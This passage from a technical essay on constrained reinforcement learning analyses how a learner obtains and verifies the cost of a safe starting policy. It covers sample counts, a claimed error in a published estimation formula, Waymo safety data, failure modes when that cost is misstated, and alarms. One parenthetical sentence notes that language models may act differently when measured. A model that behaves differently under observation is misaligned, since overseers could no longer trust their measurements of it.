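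Liu, Li and Yang show that five million episodes is not a minimum. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to return a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. An operator could use it to find a starting policy by setting a stricter threshold. With a threshold of 1.25 and ε = 0.25, the returned mixture would cost at most 1.5, after about 50,000/0.0625 = 800,000 episodes. The operator would have to know that a cost of 1.25 is attainable. The episode count also omits constants, which are large because the algorithm multiplies its uncertainty allowances by about 51 and 60.

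If the returned policy must not exceed the threshold at all, the count rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²), which is five million again for ε = 1 and ρ = 1. The algorithm then needs ρ as an input, which somebody without a safe policy is unlikely to know.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Whether a total of 50 million is tolerable depends on what it measures. In the theory, the environment resets after each episode, so a learner that crashes in episode 1 has an intact car in episode 2, and even a fatal accident adds at most 8 to the total. The main objection to the whole view is that the first real crash may destroy the only machine or kill somebody, which would make the remaining five million episodes of the search irrelevant.

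Such harm calls for a very low threshold because each violation matters so much, but a low threshold makes the search much longer. With τ = 0.001, the Slater margin cannot exceed 0.001 either, and the search grows from five million episodes to five trillion.

Supporters can reply that the search can run in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. If a simulated episode takes a millisecond, five million take less than an hour and a half. Simulation probably won't reduce the number of trials much, because Liu, Li and Yang's count for a policy that never exceeds the threshold already matches a known lower limit for learners that can query a simulator in any state. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) study such learners with several constraints in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. Their bound grows in proportion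 to the number of constraints if small violations are acceptable, and with the cube of that number if they are not, so going from one constraint to three multiplies the stricter bound by 27.

The reply is a good one, but a policy with slack in the simulator may have none on the road, as the previous section explained. A closed track narrows this gap but doesn't remove it, because it has no children running into the road. For irreversible harm, then, this view gives the operator a way to find a safe policy inside a model when nobody can name one, but the operator still has to justify the model.

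The case for searching in the real environment is much better when violations are small, recoverable and frequent. Stradi and colleagues mention programs that bid in advertising auctions on a budget, where an early overspend costs money and nothing else. (Asking a human to take over at dangerous moments is another option, which a later section discusses.)

### Testing whether any safe policy exists

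Bounded-violation methods still assume that a strictly safe policy exists. If none does, the slack totals in CSTRL-US never grow as the stopping test requires. The test can confirm that a safe policy exists but not that none does, so the search keeps breaking the limit until the operator stops it.

Gangrade and colleagues designed a test that can give either answer. It applies to single decisions instead of whole episodes. The tester chooses an action x, described by d numbers, and observes a noisy score for each constraint. The average scores are Ax, where A is an unknown table of coefficients, and an action is safe if all its average scores are at least 0. Everything depends on the sign of

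Γ = max over x of min over i of (Ax)ᵢ,

the worst score of the safest action. Γ plays the same part here as ρ does in the search, except that it can be negative.

In each round, the test picks an action and a table A compatible with the data, choosing the pair that makes the worst score as high as possible. It tries the action and adds the observed score for the constraint with that worst score to a running total. The total tends to rise by about Γ per round if a safe action exists, and falls if none does, because even the most promising actions keep failing. The test stops when the total is further from zero than noise and estimation errors could explain. It concludes that a safe action exists if the total is positive and that none exists if it is negative, and this conclusion is wrong with probability at most δ.

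The expected number of rounds grows roughly as d²/Γ². Gangrade and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, any reliable test needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as d/Γ², because if only one of d basic options is safe, the tester has to look through them to find it. The formulas for earlier tests, which handled a finite list of options and a single constraint, left out the rounds this search takes because they assumed an extremely small δ.

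Testing whether a safe action exists is usually much quicker than searching for the best one. Suppose a firm wants as much work as possible from its contractors while keeping quality above a minimum standard. The best plan probably uses some contractors who barely meet the standard, and confirming that they do takes many samples. The firm can show that the standard is attainable by checking only its best contractors, who pass by a wide margin.

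A negative result can save an operator from searching endlessly, and is a reason to change the machine or the limit. But the test tries actions before anyone knows whether they are safe, so it has to run where violations are acceptable. Choosing the most promising action exactly is also computationally hard, even with one constraint, and Gangrade and colleagues used an approximation in their simulations. In tasks with many steps, the tester also would not know in advance which situations each policy leads to.

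## How the slack of a starting policy can be known

The search in the previous section measures the slack of the policy it finds, but it runs unsafe episodes in the process. An operator who already has a policy, such as an incumbent controller or a clone, still needs a bound b on its true cost c₀. Theorists tend to treat this as a minor matter. Liu and colleagues first assume that the learner knows c₀, then say that the learner can instead run the policy and average the costs. Li and colleagues likewise write that a learner with a known safe policy can estimate that policy's costs by running it repeatedly.

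The objection is that running a policy thousands of times to estimate c₀ is acceptable only if the policy is safe, and whether it is safe depends on c₀.

### Running the policy until the slack is clear

The procedure that Liu and colleagues describe in an appendix is simple. After k episodes with the starting policy, let ĉ be the average total cost so far and R an error radius. The radius is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost stays within R of the average after every episode. The learner continues until

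τ − ĉ ≥ 3R,

and then takes b = ĉ + R as the claimed cost.

Since c₀ is at most ĉ + R, b is a valid upper bound on c₀. This bound is one radius above ĉ, and τ is at least three radii above ĉ, so the claimed margin d = τ − b is at least 2R. Since c₀ is at least ĉ − R, the true slack exceeds d by at most 2R. The claimed margin is therefore at least half the true slack. In the running example, where the policy's true cost is 1, b is at most 1.5.

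The length of the procedure depends on R. An episode costs between 0 and H, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives

R = H √( ln(2K/δ) / (2k) ).

The number of planned episodes K appears because the learner checks after every episode and all the checks have to be right. The test can still fail after k episodes only if the true slack is below 4R, so the learner is sure to finish once R has fallen to a quarter of the slack. This happens at

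k = 8H² ln(2K/δ) / slack².

With a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5. A slack of 1 then takes up to 14,000 episodes, and a slack of 0.1 takes up to 1.4 million, which is more than the whole run contains.

These are worst cases. If the average settles at exactly 1, the test passes after about 7,900 episodes with b = 1.33. An inequality that accounts for the observed variance also needs fewer episodes when their costs vary little. With a standard deviation of 1, it reduces the 14,000 to about 3,000.

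### A missing factor in the published formula

Liu and colleagues arrive at a far smaller number. Their bound is 16 ln(2K/δ)/(H · slack²), or about 28 episodes for a slack of 1, and it gets smaller as episodes get longer.

The difference comes from the radius Liu and colleagues use, √(ln(2K/δ)/(kH)). It would be right for the average cost per step if all kH steps were independent measurements. But they compare it with τ and ĉ, which are totals for whole episodes. A total is H times the average step, so its radius must be H times as wide, which raises the count from 28 to 2,800. The steps of an episode are also not independent, since a bad start can make all ten of them costly. Allowing for this dependence raises the count to 14,000.

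| True slack | Formula of Liu and colleagues | Corrected radius | Formula of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 14,000 | 14,600 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 56,000 | 58,200 |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 1.4 million | 1.46 million |

A small example confirms that the shorter test is unreliable. Suppose a policy costs 10 in foggy episodes, which make up 15 per cent of the total, and nothing in clear ones. It is safe, with an expected cost of 1.5. The policy passes the test as published if the first four episodes are clear, which has a probability of 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent. The learner then takes b = 0.66, less than half the true cost, although the operator asked for an error probability of at most 5 per cent. With the corrected radius, even a record with no costs passes only after 1,970 episodes.

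Li and colleagues use the same three-radii test with a radius that grows in proportion to H. Their bound is 8H² ln(4nT/δ)/slack² for n constraints and T episodes, which matches the corrected bound except in the logarithm. The slip does not affect the main theorem about OptPess-LP, because that theorem takes c₀ as given. But it makes cost estimation look 500 times easier than it is in the running example, which may be partly why theorists worry so little about it.

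### What protects the estimation runs

The only safeguard for the 14,000 episodes is the assumption that the starting policy is safe. Li and colleagues prove that every policy their learner runs while estimating costs is safe, but the learner runs only the starting policy in this phase, and they assume that policy is safe.

Suppose the assumption is false, as it is for the driving controller described earlier, which needed a human supervisor and has a cost of 2.2 per episode when it drives alone. The test is very unlikely to pass, so the learner runs the controller for all million episodes, and the total violation reaches 200,000. Neither paper's procedure includes a warning for this case. The operator can't distinguish this learner from one whose starting policy is safe with a slack of only 0.05, because that learner would normally still be testing after a million episodes too.

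An operator can add a second test that raises an alarm when ĉ − R exceeds τ. For the controller whose cost is 2.2, the alarm typically goes off after about 22,000 episodes, all of them unsafe. If the cost is exactly 2, neither test is likely to ever trigger.

Theorists can reply that the operator already knows from another source that the policy is safe, and lacks only its exact cost. This is reasonable when the other source is a physical argument. An engineer may be certain that a car limited to walking pace stays well below the threshold without knowing whether its cost is 0.3 or 0.9. The reply is much weaker when the source is an impression that the policy has worked well so far, because that impression is itself an estimate of c₀, made without a record or an error radius. Estimation runs can put a figure on a safety claim that has other support, but using them to provide that support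 means taking the risk that the starting policy was meant to remove.

### Harms too rare to count

A record of ordinary length usually contains none of the worst harms, so their rate cannot be estimated by averaging. If a policy causes a crash with probability p in each run, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So n runs without a crash rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any crash rate above about 3/n.

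If a crash has a cost of 10 and everything else has a cost of 0, the bound on expected cost after n clean episodes is b = 30/n, so 30 clean episodes are enough for b = 1. But with τ = 0.001, the previous section's example of a threshold for irreversible harm, getting the bound down to half the threshold requires 60,000 clean episodes. A single crash raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the operator needs over 50% more episodes to get the same bound.

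The rule also assumes that the operator chose the policy before looking at its record. Suppose an operator has 20 candidate controllers, each with a crash rate of 3/n. Each has a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one has a clean record is 64 per cent. An operator who picks that controller as the starting policy and reports 3/n as an upper limit on its crash rate cannot claim 95 per cent confidence in that limit.

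Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

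That is the most favourable case, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, and showing that it is 5 per cent safer takes 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one can show that a fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

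### Waymo's record as a measurement of slack

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's most favourable case. This is the best available example of a large record for an existing policy.

However, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 serious crashes, reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a turning Waymo and landing in the path of another car. Even if this were the only death, the 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would have to drive a total of 435 million miles to bring it down to the benchmark of 1.09. That benchmark is rough, since it includes freeways and counts a death once however many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo says it has not yet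 driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

The same record gives much stronger evidence of slack for serious injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. If the threshold is the human rate, even a cautious upper limit of eight for Waymo would leave a very large slack.

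When the threshold is the human rate, the slack depends on estimates of both τ and c₀. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. It finds that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this adjustment, and the reduction would be about 74 per cent without it. Waymo's rate is well below the human rate either way, but a policy with a small slack could have none left without the adjustment.

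Somebody also has to decide which harms count toward the safety limit. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to drive around it without touching it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and includes only crashes in which someone hits or is hit by a Waymo, so it counts this harm as zero. The comparison is fair, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, but a safety limit is meant to cover this kind of harm.

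An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found similar but less uniform results. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. The crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall, 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small. An operator in Austin who used the overall figure would have claimed a slack that the local data could not support.

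Waymo's miles also come from many successive versions of its software. In the theory, each version is a different policy with its own c₀. Waymo pools the miles because smaller portions of the data would support weaker conclusions. It approves a new version through a safety case, a structured argument with test results that it completes before release, and later uses the mileage to check that argument.

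A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, recommends this way of thinking. Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles a car has driven. The contributor and colleagues instead start with what someone could claim about the car before it drove, since nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and ask how much the driving adds.

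Suppose a policy either never crashes or crashes in 1 per cent of its runs. An engineer who began by thinking these equally likely should, after 300 clean runs, still give a probability of 4.7 per cent to the policy being one that crashes. If earlier tests had already reduced that probability to 10 per cent, the same 300 runs would bring it down to 0.5 per cent. This is the best answer to the charge of circularity, but the 0.5 per cent is justified only if the earlier tests justified the 10 per cent.

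### Estimating the cost from logs

An incumbent's log can replace the estimation runs. The incumbent has already been run, so averaging its logged costs puts nobody at further risk. Using the log also takes fewer episodes, because the engineer checks once instead of after every episode. If 2,400 logged episodes cost 1 on average, Hoeffding's inequality gives b = 1.25 with 95 per cent confidence. The log must include the cost of every episode, and its conditions must match those in which the learner will work.

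A log can even provide an estimate for a policy that has never run. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed a method that does this with a stated level of confidence. Suppose a policy μ produced the log and an engineer wants to know the cost of another policy, π. The engineer gives each logged episode the weight

w = [ π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) ] × … × [ π(a_H|s_H)/μ(a_H|s_H) ],

which is the probability of the episode's actions under π divided by their probability under μ. Episodes that resemble what π would do count for more. The average of w times the episode's cost then equals C(π) in expectation, as long as μ sometimes takes every action that π might take.

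This is difficult because the weights multiply over the steps. If π chooses an action with probability 0.9 at each step and μ chooses it with probability 0.5, an episode in which μ chose it ten times has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or 357. The weighted cost of one episode can then be as high as 3,570 instead of 10. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 127,000 times as many episodes, or 1.8 billion instead of 14,000.

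Thomas and colleagues cap the largest weights, which narrows the range and makes the estimate too low. A low estimate is cautious for rewards but would be dangerous for costs. An engineer can avoid the problem by applying the method to 10 minus the cost, since underestimating that quantity means overestimating the cost.

Weighting cannot make up for actions missing from the log. The supervised controller's log, for example, has no episode in which the controller carried on alone when serious harm was about to happen, so there is nothing to weight. Kalra and Paddock mention that car developers analyse a supervisor's interventions afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed without them. This analysis is sensible, but its result is a model's prediction and depends on the model's error bounds.

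*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) builds such a model from logs. Its practical algorithm assumes that the model makes no errors about the actions the existing policy takes, because the log usually comes from running that policy and so contains plenty of data about them.

Petrik and colleagues also explain why the standard test fails when an engineer accounts for the uncertainty. The test accepts a new policy only if its worst plausible result beats the existing policy's best plausible result. If the existing policy's cost could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 given the data, that policy fails the test against itself, because 1.8 is worse than 0.5. Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within each environment that the data allow, so anything that would raise both costs equally cancels out.

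With this method, an engineer can show that a new policy is no worse than the old one without knowing either policy's cost. This is enough for a company that only wants to avoid doing worse, but it doesn't show that the new policy meets a fixed threshold, because a policy that lowers the cost from 2.2 to 2.1 is still unsafe.

(All of these methods also assume that a policy acts the same way whether or not somebody is measuring it, which a later section questions for language models.)

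### How a measured slack expires

A bound on c₀ describes the period in which somebody collected the data. If the cost can drift, old data become misleading, and a longer record stops helping. Suppose the cost can change by at most v per episode. The average over the last k episodes may then differ from today's cost by vk/2 because of drift, in addition to the usual error radius, so the total error is at most

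H √( ln(2K/δ) / (2k) ) + vk/2.

A longer record makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. If the cost can rise by 0.1 every 10,000 episodes, the error is smallest, at 0.31, when the record covers the last 20,600 episodes. More data does not reduce it further, so this method cannot show that a policy with a slack of 0.2 is safe. If the cost can rise ten times as fast, the smallest error is 0.67.

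Drift also uses up a margin after it has been measured. The learner that stopped after 7,900 episodes with b = 1.33 has a claimed margin of 0.67. At the slower rate of drift, the bound b might have to rise to 2 after 67,000 episodes, which would leave no margin. The operator planned a million episodes. S-OPS collects new data on the starting policy's cost whenever it falls back on that policy, but OptPess-LP may never run the policy again after the switch, so its estimate may never be updated.

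Waymo's results give some reason to think that drift can be slow in practice. At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. The estimate was the same after more than 220 million miles, in figures published in June that included Atlanta for the first time (Waymo, 2026), and again after 271 million. But these figures are cumulative, so they respond slowly to change. If the injury rate had doubled in the latest quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79 per cent. Also, none of the five cities gets much snow, so the record provides no information about a winter in Chicago.

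The threshold can drift too. The rate of deaths caused by American drivers fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicle design improved. A driverless car with a constant rate of 1.0 would have had a slack of 0.73 in 1994 and 0.09 in 2013.

An operator can deal with drift by measuring again, but this requires recent data. Companies in the United States must report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the severity of each remaining crash. Its study appeared in July 2026, but the data ended in 2024. IIHS concluded that the present reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

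## What happens when the starting policy's cost is wrong

A claimed cost can be wrong from the start or go out of date, and the learner will use it anyway. Liu and colleagues, like Zuo and Stradi, prove safety for any claimed cost b at or above the true cost c₀. Bura and colleagues assume the learner knows c₀ exactly. None of these proofs covers a claimed cost below c₀, so most of the cases below are derived from the algorithms' published rules rather than stated in the papers. The cases use the running example, with threshold τ = 2 and claimed cost b = 1.

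### When the claim is too high

Suppose the starting policy really costs 0.5. S-OPS, which uses the mixing rule, still runs an untested candidate in one episode out of nine. If the candidate costs 10, the expected cost is 8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 10 = 1.56, which is 0.44 below the allowance. If the claimed cost had been correct, the learner could have run the candidate in 16 per cent of episodes instead of 11. The error slows learning but does not push the expected cost over the allowance.

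Larger overstatements slow learning more. If a policy's true cost is 1 and a cautious engineer reports b = 1.8, the untested candidate runs in only one episode out of 41. Zuo and Stradi's regret bound for S-OPS becomes five times as large, because it is inversely proportional to the claimed margin. At b = 2 the formula gives λ = 1, and the learner never tries an untested policy, although the starting policy has a slack of 1.

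Overstating the starting policy's cost both helps and hurts OptPess-LP, which uses the switching rule. Reporting 1.8 instead of 1 raises the midpoint from 1.5 to 1.9, so the starting policy passes the test sooner. In the problem with two states and two actions from the first section, the wait falls from 4.6 million episodes to 1.4 million. But the starting policy's pessimistic cost may then be just below 1.9, in which case a blend can follow an unfamiliar policy with a pessimistic cost of 10 in only one episode out of 81, compared with one in 17 when the reported cost is 1. The learner also adds a bonus about five times as large to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions, so it keeps trying them for longer. The regret bound again grows in inverse proportion to the claimed margin.

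### Silent lock-in under the switching rule

Suppose the claimed cost is too low. OptPess-LP stops using the starting policy only when that policy's pessimistic cost drops below 1.5. If the error ranges hold, the pessimistic cost never drops below the true cost c₀, so the outcome depends on how c₀ compares with 1.5 and 2.

With c₀ = 1.2, every episode is safe, because the starting policy costs less than 2 and the learner compares only pessimistic costs with τ after the switch. The reward bonus is still large enough, because the proof by Liu and colleagues relies on the starting policy having passed the midpoint test, not on its true cost. But the switch comes later, because the allowance for uncertainty must shrink to 0.3 instead of 0.5, which takes (0.5/0.3)² = 2.8 times as many episodes. In the two-state problem, that is 12.9 million episodes, and the operator planned only ten million.

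With c₀ = 1.7, the starting policy is still safe, but its pessimistic cost can never fall to 1.5. The learner therefore runs the starting policy forever and never improves, so the sublinear regret guarantee fails.

This lock-in is hard to notice because a healthy learner also spends a long time on its starting policy. Bura and colleagues, for example, observed long stretches even with correct costs, having computed the starting policies from fully known environments. When the pessimistic cost is above the midpoint, the algorithm collects more data, which cannot help at c₀ = 1.7. In general, lock-in occurs when the claimed cost is too low by at least half the claimed margin.

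With c₀ = 2.3, the learner is stuck in the same way on an unsafe policy. It exceeds the limit by 0.3 per episode on average, which adds up to 300 over 1,000 episodes and 300,000 over a million. After 1,000 episodes, the average recorded cost will probably be above 2, but bad luck could still explain that. After about 10,000, it no longer could. The learner has this evidence, but the algorithm never uses it to check whether the starting policy is safe.

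The learner may even have proof that a different policy is safe. Suppose the starting policy tosses a coin at each step between an action that costs nothing and one that costs 0.46, for an average total of 2.3 per episode. As the learner collects data about both actions, the pessimistic cost of always taking the free action eventually falls below 2. But OptPess-LP tests only the starting policy before the switch, so it doesn't consider this one.

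A designer could remove this trap by letting the learner switch as soon as any policy has a pessimistic cost of at most τ. The learner's choices would still be safe for the same reason as before. But the proof of low regret relies on the midpoint test, so the designer would need a new proof.

### Violations from a safe policy under the mixing rule

An error in b has a different effect on S-OPS. Let ε = c₀ − b be the amount by which the claim is too low, and let w be the candidate's pessimistic cost. The learner runs the starting policy with probability λ = (w − τ)/(w − b), so

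expected cost ≤ λ(b + ε) + (1 − λ)w = τ + λε.

With c₀ = 1.7 and w = 10, λ is 8/9 and the bound is 2 + 8/9 × 0.7 = 2.62. The mixture can therefore exceed the limit of 2, even though the starting policy is safe and the learner's estimates of the candidate are sound. Given the starting policy's true cost, the learner would run the candidate in about one episode out of 28. Instead it runs the candidate in one out of nine, about three times as often as the real slack allows.

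The same error does not make OptPess-LP unsafe, because the algorithm would run this starting policy forever. The switching rule therefore better protects an operator who is sure that a policy is safe but unsure by how much, though the algorithm may learn nothing.

### When loose estimates hide the error

The bound of 2.62 assumes that the candidate really costs 10. Most untested policies cost far less than their pessimistic estimate. If the candidate's true cost is v, the mixture's expected cost is λc₀ + (1 − λ)v, which stays within the threshold as long as

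v ≤ w − ε(w − τ)/d,

where d = τ − b is the claimed margin. With w = 10, ε = 0.7 and d = 1, the right-hand side is 4.4. A candidate that costs 2.6 is well below that, and the mixture costs only 8/9 × 1.7 + 1/9 × 2.6 = 1.8.

Better data can then turn a safe mixture into an unsafe one. Suppose the learner narrows the candidate's cost to between 1.9 and 3. The candidate is still permitted because its optimistic cost is below 2. But w is now 3, so λ is 1/2, and the mixture costs 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 2.15. The operator saw no violations in the early episodes and may have stopped watching closely. The violations end when the optimistic cost rises above 2 and the learner drops the candidate, but the learner may then pick another one with the same problem.

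Small errors in the starting policy's cost often cause no violation. A permitted candidate has an optimistic cost of at most τ. If its true cost is no higher than the middle of its estimated range, then v is at most (τ + w)/2, and the condition above holds whenever ε is at most d/2. In the running example, a true cost of up to 1.5 would cause no violation with such candidates. The error ranges in these algorithms are usually very wide, and the true cost is often near the middle, but this is not guaranteed because the proofs allow it to lie anywhere in the range.

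### How large the total can get

Since each episode exceeds the threshold by at most λε, the total violation is at most ε times the sum of the λs. Zuo and Stradi bound that sum to limit regret, and their argument applies here if it doesn't rely on b being right.

Rearranging the mixing rule gives

λ = (1 − λ)(w − τ)/d,

which is true whatever the starting policy costs. A lemma in their paper then limits the sum of (1 − λ)(w − τ) over all episodes in which w exceeds τ. Its proof needs the error ranges to hold and some safe policy to exist, so that the set of candidates is never empty. It also needs the learner to fix λ before each episode. The claimed cost enters only through λ, and the estimation bounds hold for any probabilities chosen in advance, including wrong ones. The lemma therefore survives a false b.

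Leaving out logarithms and terms that don't grow with the number of episodes K, the result is

total violation ≤ (ε/d) × a constant × H·X·√(AK),

where A is the number of actions and X is the number of states when each step has its own copy of them. A run that is a hundred times as long can have ten times the total violation. The average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, but the zero-violation guarantee is gone. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm SV-OPS achieves the same rate of growth without any starting policy, so a false claim can cost the operator much of what the starting policy was supposed to provide.

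The comparison with OptPess-LP reverses when the starting policy is unsafe. With c₀ = 2.3, the first mixtures in S-OPS can cost up to 3.16, which is more than the starting policy alone. But S-OPS gathers data about other policies from the beginning, and it stops using the starting policy when it has a candidate with w ≤ 2. Its total violation grows with the square root of K, while OptPess-LP's grows in proportion to K, so S-OPS has the smaller total violation over a long enough run.

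S-OPS also gets stuck when no policy appears to satisfy the constraint, even with optimistic estimates. It then sets λ = 1, which means it runs the starting policy with certainty. Zuo and Stradi prove that this situation cannot arise while the error ranges hold and a safe policy exists. So when it does arise, the most likely explanation is that every policy is unsafe, including the starting policy. It would make more sense for the algorithm to stop and alert the operator.

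### DOPE's fixed initial phase

DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, doesn't test the starting policy at all. It runs it for a preset number of episodes, on the order of

K₀ = S²AH⁴/d²,

where S is the number of states. From then on, it solves an optimisation problem in every episode to find the most promising policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. With two states, two actions and d = 1, the initial phase lasts about 80,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

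If the starting policy costs 2.3, all 80,000 episodes are unsafe, and the total violation reaches 24,000. After that the learner may recover. The safety proof for the later policies relies only on the error ranges and on the optimisation problem having a solution, so those policies are safe whatever b was. In the coin-toss example, DOPE could move on to the free action, while OptPess-LP would stay where it was.

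The problem the learner solves each episode may have no solution. Bura and colleagues choose K₀ so that the allowance for uncertainty about the starting policy fits inside its margin. If the claimed margin is 1 but the true margin is 0.3, an allowance of 1 is far too large for the real policy, whose pessimistic cost could be 2.7. The allowance has to shrink to 0.3, which takes about eleven times as many episodes. Until then, the learner may have no policy to run, because the published algorithm has no step for episodes in which the problem has no solution.

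The programmer could keep running the starting policy until the solver finds a solution. With c₀ = 1.7, the learner would then start exploring after roughly 900,000 episodes, and every episode until then would be safe. The programmer might instead relax the limit until the solver returns an answer, which could put an unsafe policy into operation.

Even the first repair may fail if the starting policy's cost is 2.3. That policy can never satisfy the pessimistic constraint, so there is no solution until the learner has enough data to show that some other policy is safe. If the starting policy always takes the same actions, it provides no data about the alternatives, and the learner could stay on the unsafe policy indefinitely, like OptPess-LP.

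A false claim can also weaken DOPE's exploration. Its reward bonus is proportional to 1/d, and the proof that this bonus is large enough uses the starting policy's true cost. With a claimed margin of 1 and a true margin of 0.3, the bonus is less than a third of what the proof requires. The learner may then reject a good policy that it hasn't tried often enough, and the regret bound may fail even though every episode is safe.

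Bura and colleagues gave the learner starting policies with known costs, so their experiments don't test what happens when the cost is wrong. In the main comparisons, the starting policy's cost was 20 per cent of the limit. Less cautious starting policies resulted in somewhat lower regret, which is evidence that the choice of a safe policy matters little when its cost is known.

### A claim that ends the search for a better policy

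An overstated margin can cause MA-OPS to keep a bad starting policy. Zuo and Stradi designed this algorithm, described in full in the next section, to find a policy with more slack before the main learning begins. It maintains an optimistic estimate of the largest slack any policy has, which starts high and falls as data accumulate. When the estimate drops to twice the claimed margin or less, the search ends and the learner keeps the starting policy.

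Suppose the best policy has a slack of 1.2 and the starting policy has a true slack of 0.3. With a correct claim of 0.3, the search could not settle on the starting policy, because the estimate would have to fall to 0.6 and it stays above 1.2 while the error ranges hold. The learner would keep searching until it found a policy with a proven slack of at least 0.6. With a claimed margin of 1, the search ends when the estimate reaches 2, and the learner enters the main phase with the worse policy and the false b, unless it has already proved that another policy has a slack of more than 1.

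The search also discards the evidence that could expose the error. Early on, the learner runs the starting policy in about eight of every nine episodes, and MA-OPS does not update its estimates after those episodes. But if the search replaces the starting policy, the learner uses its own pessimistic estimate as the new policy's claimed cost, so a false b has no further effect.

### Alarms

The simplest safeguard is the previous section's alarm for an unsafe starting policy. The published versions of OptPess-LP, S-OPS and DOPE have no such alarm, but they already collect the data it needs. The learner could compute an optimistic cost for the starting policy and alert the operator if it exceeded τ. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimistic costs in OptPess-PrimalDual do not exceed the true costs as long as the error ranges hold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most δ.

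An alarm based on their formula would be very slow because the formula allows separately for errors in every cost and every transition. In the two-state problem, it would need 12.9 million episodes to detect a true cost of 2.3. Averaging the total costs of whole episodes, as in the previous section, is much faster because it needs no model of the environment.

An operator should also set an alarm at b. A cost above b proves that the safety calculation started from a wrong number, though the policy may still be safe. The table gives the typical number of starting-policy episodes before each alarm, for a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05.

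| True cost | Alarm at b = 1 | Alarm at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 21,900 | – |
| 1.7 | 1,800 | – |
| 2.3 | 520 | 9,700 |

For the unsafe policy, the other alarm takes about nineteen times as long to go off as the alarm at b. The total violation under OptPess-LP is about 160 when the alarm at b goes off, compared with 2,900 when the other one does. For the policy with cost 1.7, only the alarm at b can reveal the lock-in in OptPess-LP or the excess exploration in S-OPS.

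A small error can cause a larger total violation than a large one before it is detected. The number of episodes needed to detect an error of ε grows with 1/ε², while the excess per episode shrinks only in proportion to ε. Under S-OPS, the total violation before the alarm at b is therefore at most about 875/ε in this example, or 1,250 for an error of 0.7 and 8,750 for an error of 0.1. These are upper limits, and loose estimates of the candidates' costs would often keep the real totals far lower.

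### Inflated claims and repeated measurement

An operator who distrusts the claimed cost can add a safety margin to it. With b = 1.7 instead of 1, S-OPS is safe for any true cost up to 1.7, but an untested candidate gets only one episode in 28 instead of one in nine. OptPess-LP doesn't lock in if the true cost is below its new midpoint of 1.85. Overstating the cost only slows learning, while understating it can break the limit, so it seems sensible to inflate b somewhat wherever the evidence for it is indirect.

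Inflating b does not help if the starting policy is unsafe, because b has to stay below τ. With DOPE it can increase the violation, because a larger b lengthens the initial phase. Raising b from 1 to 1.8 makes that phase 25 times as long, about 2 million episodes in the earlier example. If the starting policy has a cost of 2.3, the violation during the phase rises from 24,000 to 600,000. Anyone who inflates b for DOPE should therefore also install the alarm at τ.

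The other remedy is to keep measuring the starting policy's cost during learning. S-OPS could separately average the costs from episodes in which it ran the starting policy, and replace b with that average plus the error radius whenever the sum is below τ. The new bound would depend only on data, however bad the original claim was. An error in b does the most harm when λ is large, which is also when the learner runs the starting policy most often and so would collect the most data on its cost. MA-OPS could keep the same separate average during its search without changing the estimates that its proof depends on.

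With a true cost of 1.7, the alarm at b goes off after about 1,800 episodes, when the error radius is 0.7. The operator then knows only that the cost is probably between 1 and 2.4. The learner has no valid margin for exploration, and the operator can't tell from the data that the starting policy is safe until about episode 9,700. To continue before then, the operator needs some other reason to believe that the policy is safe, such as a physical limit on the harm it can do.

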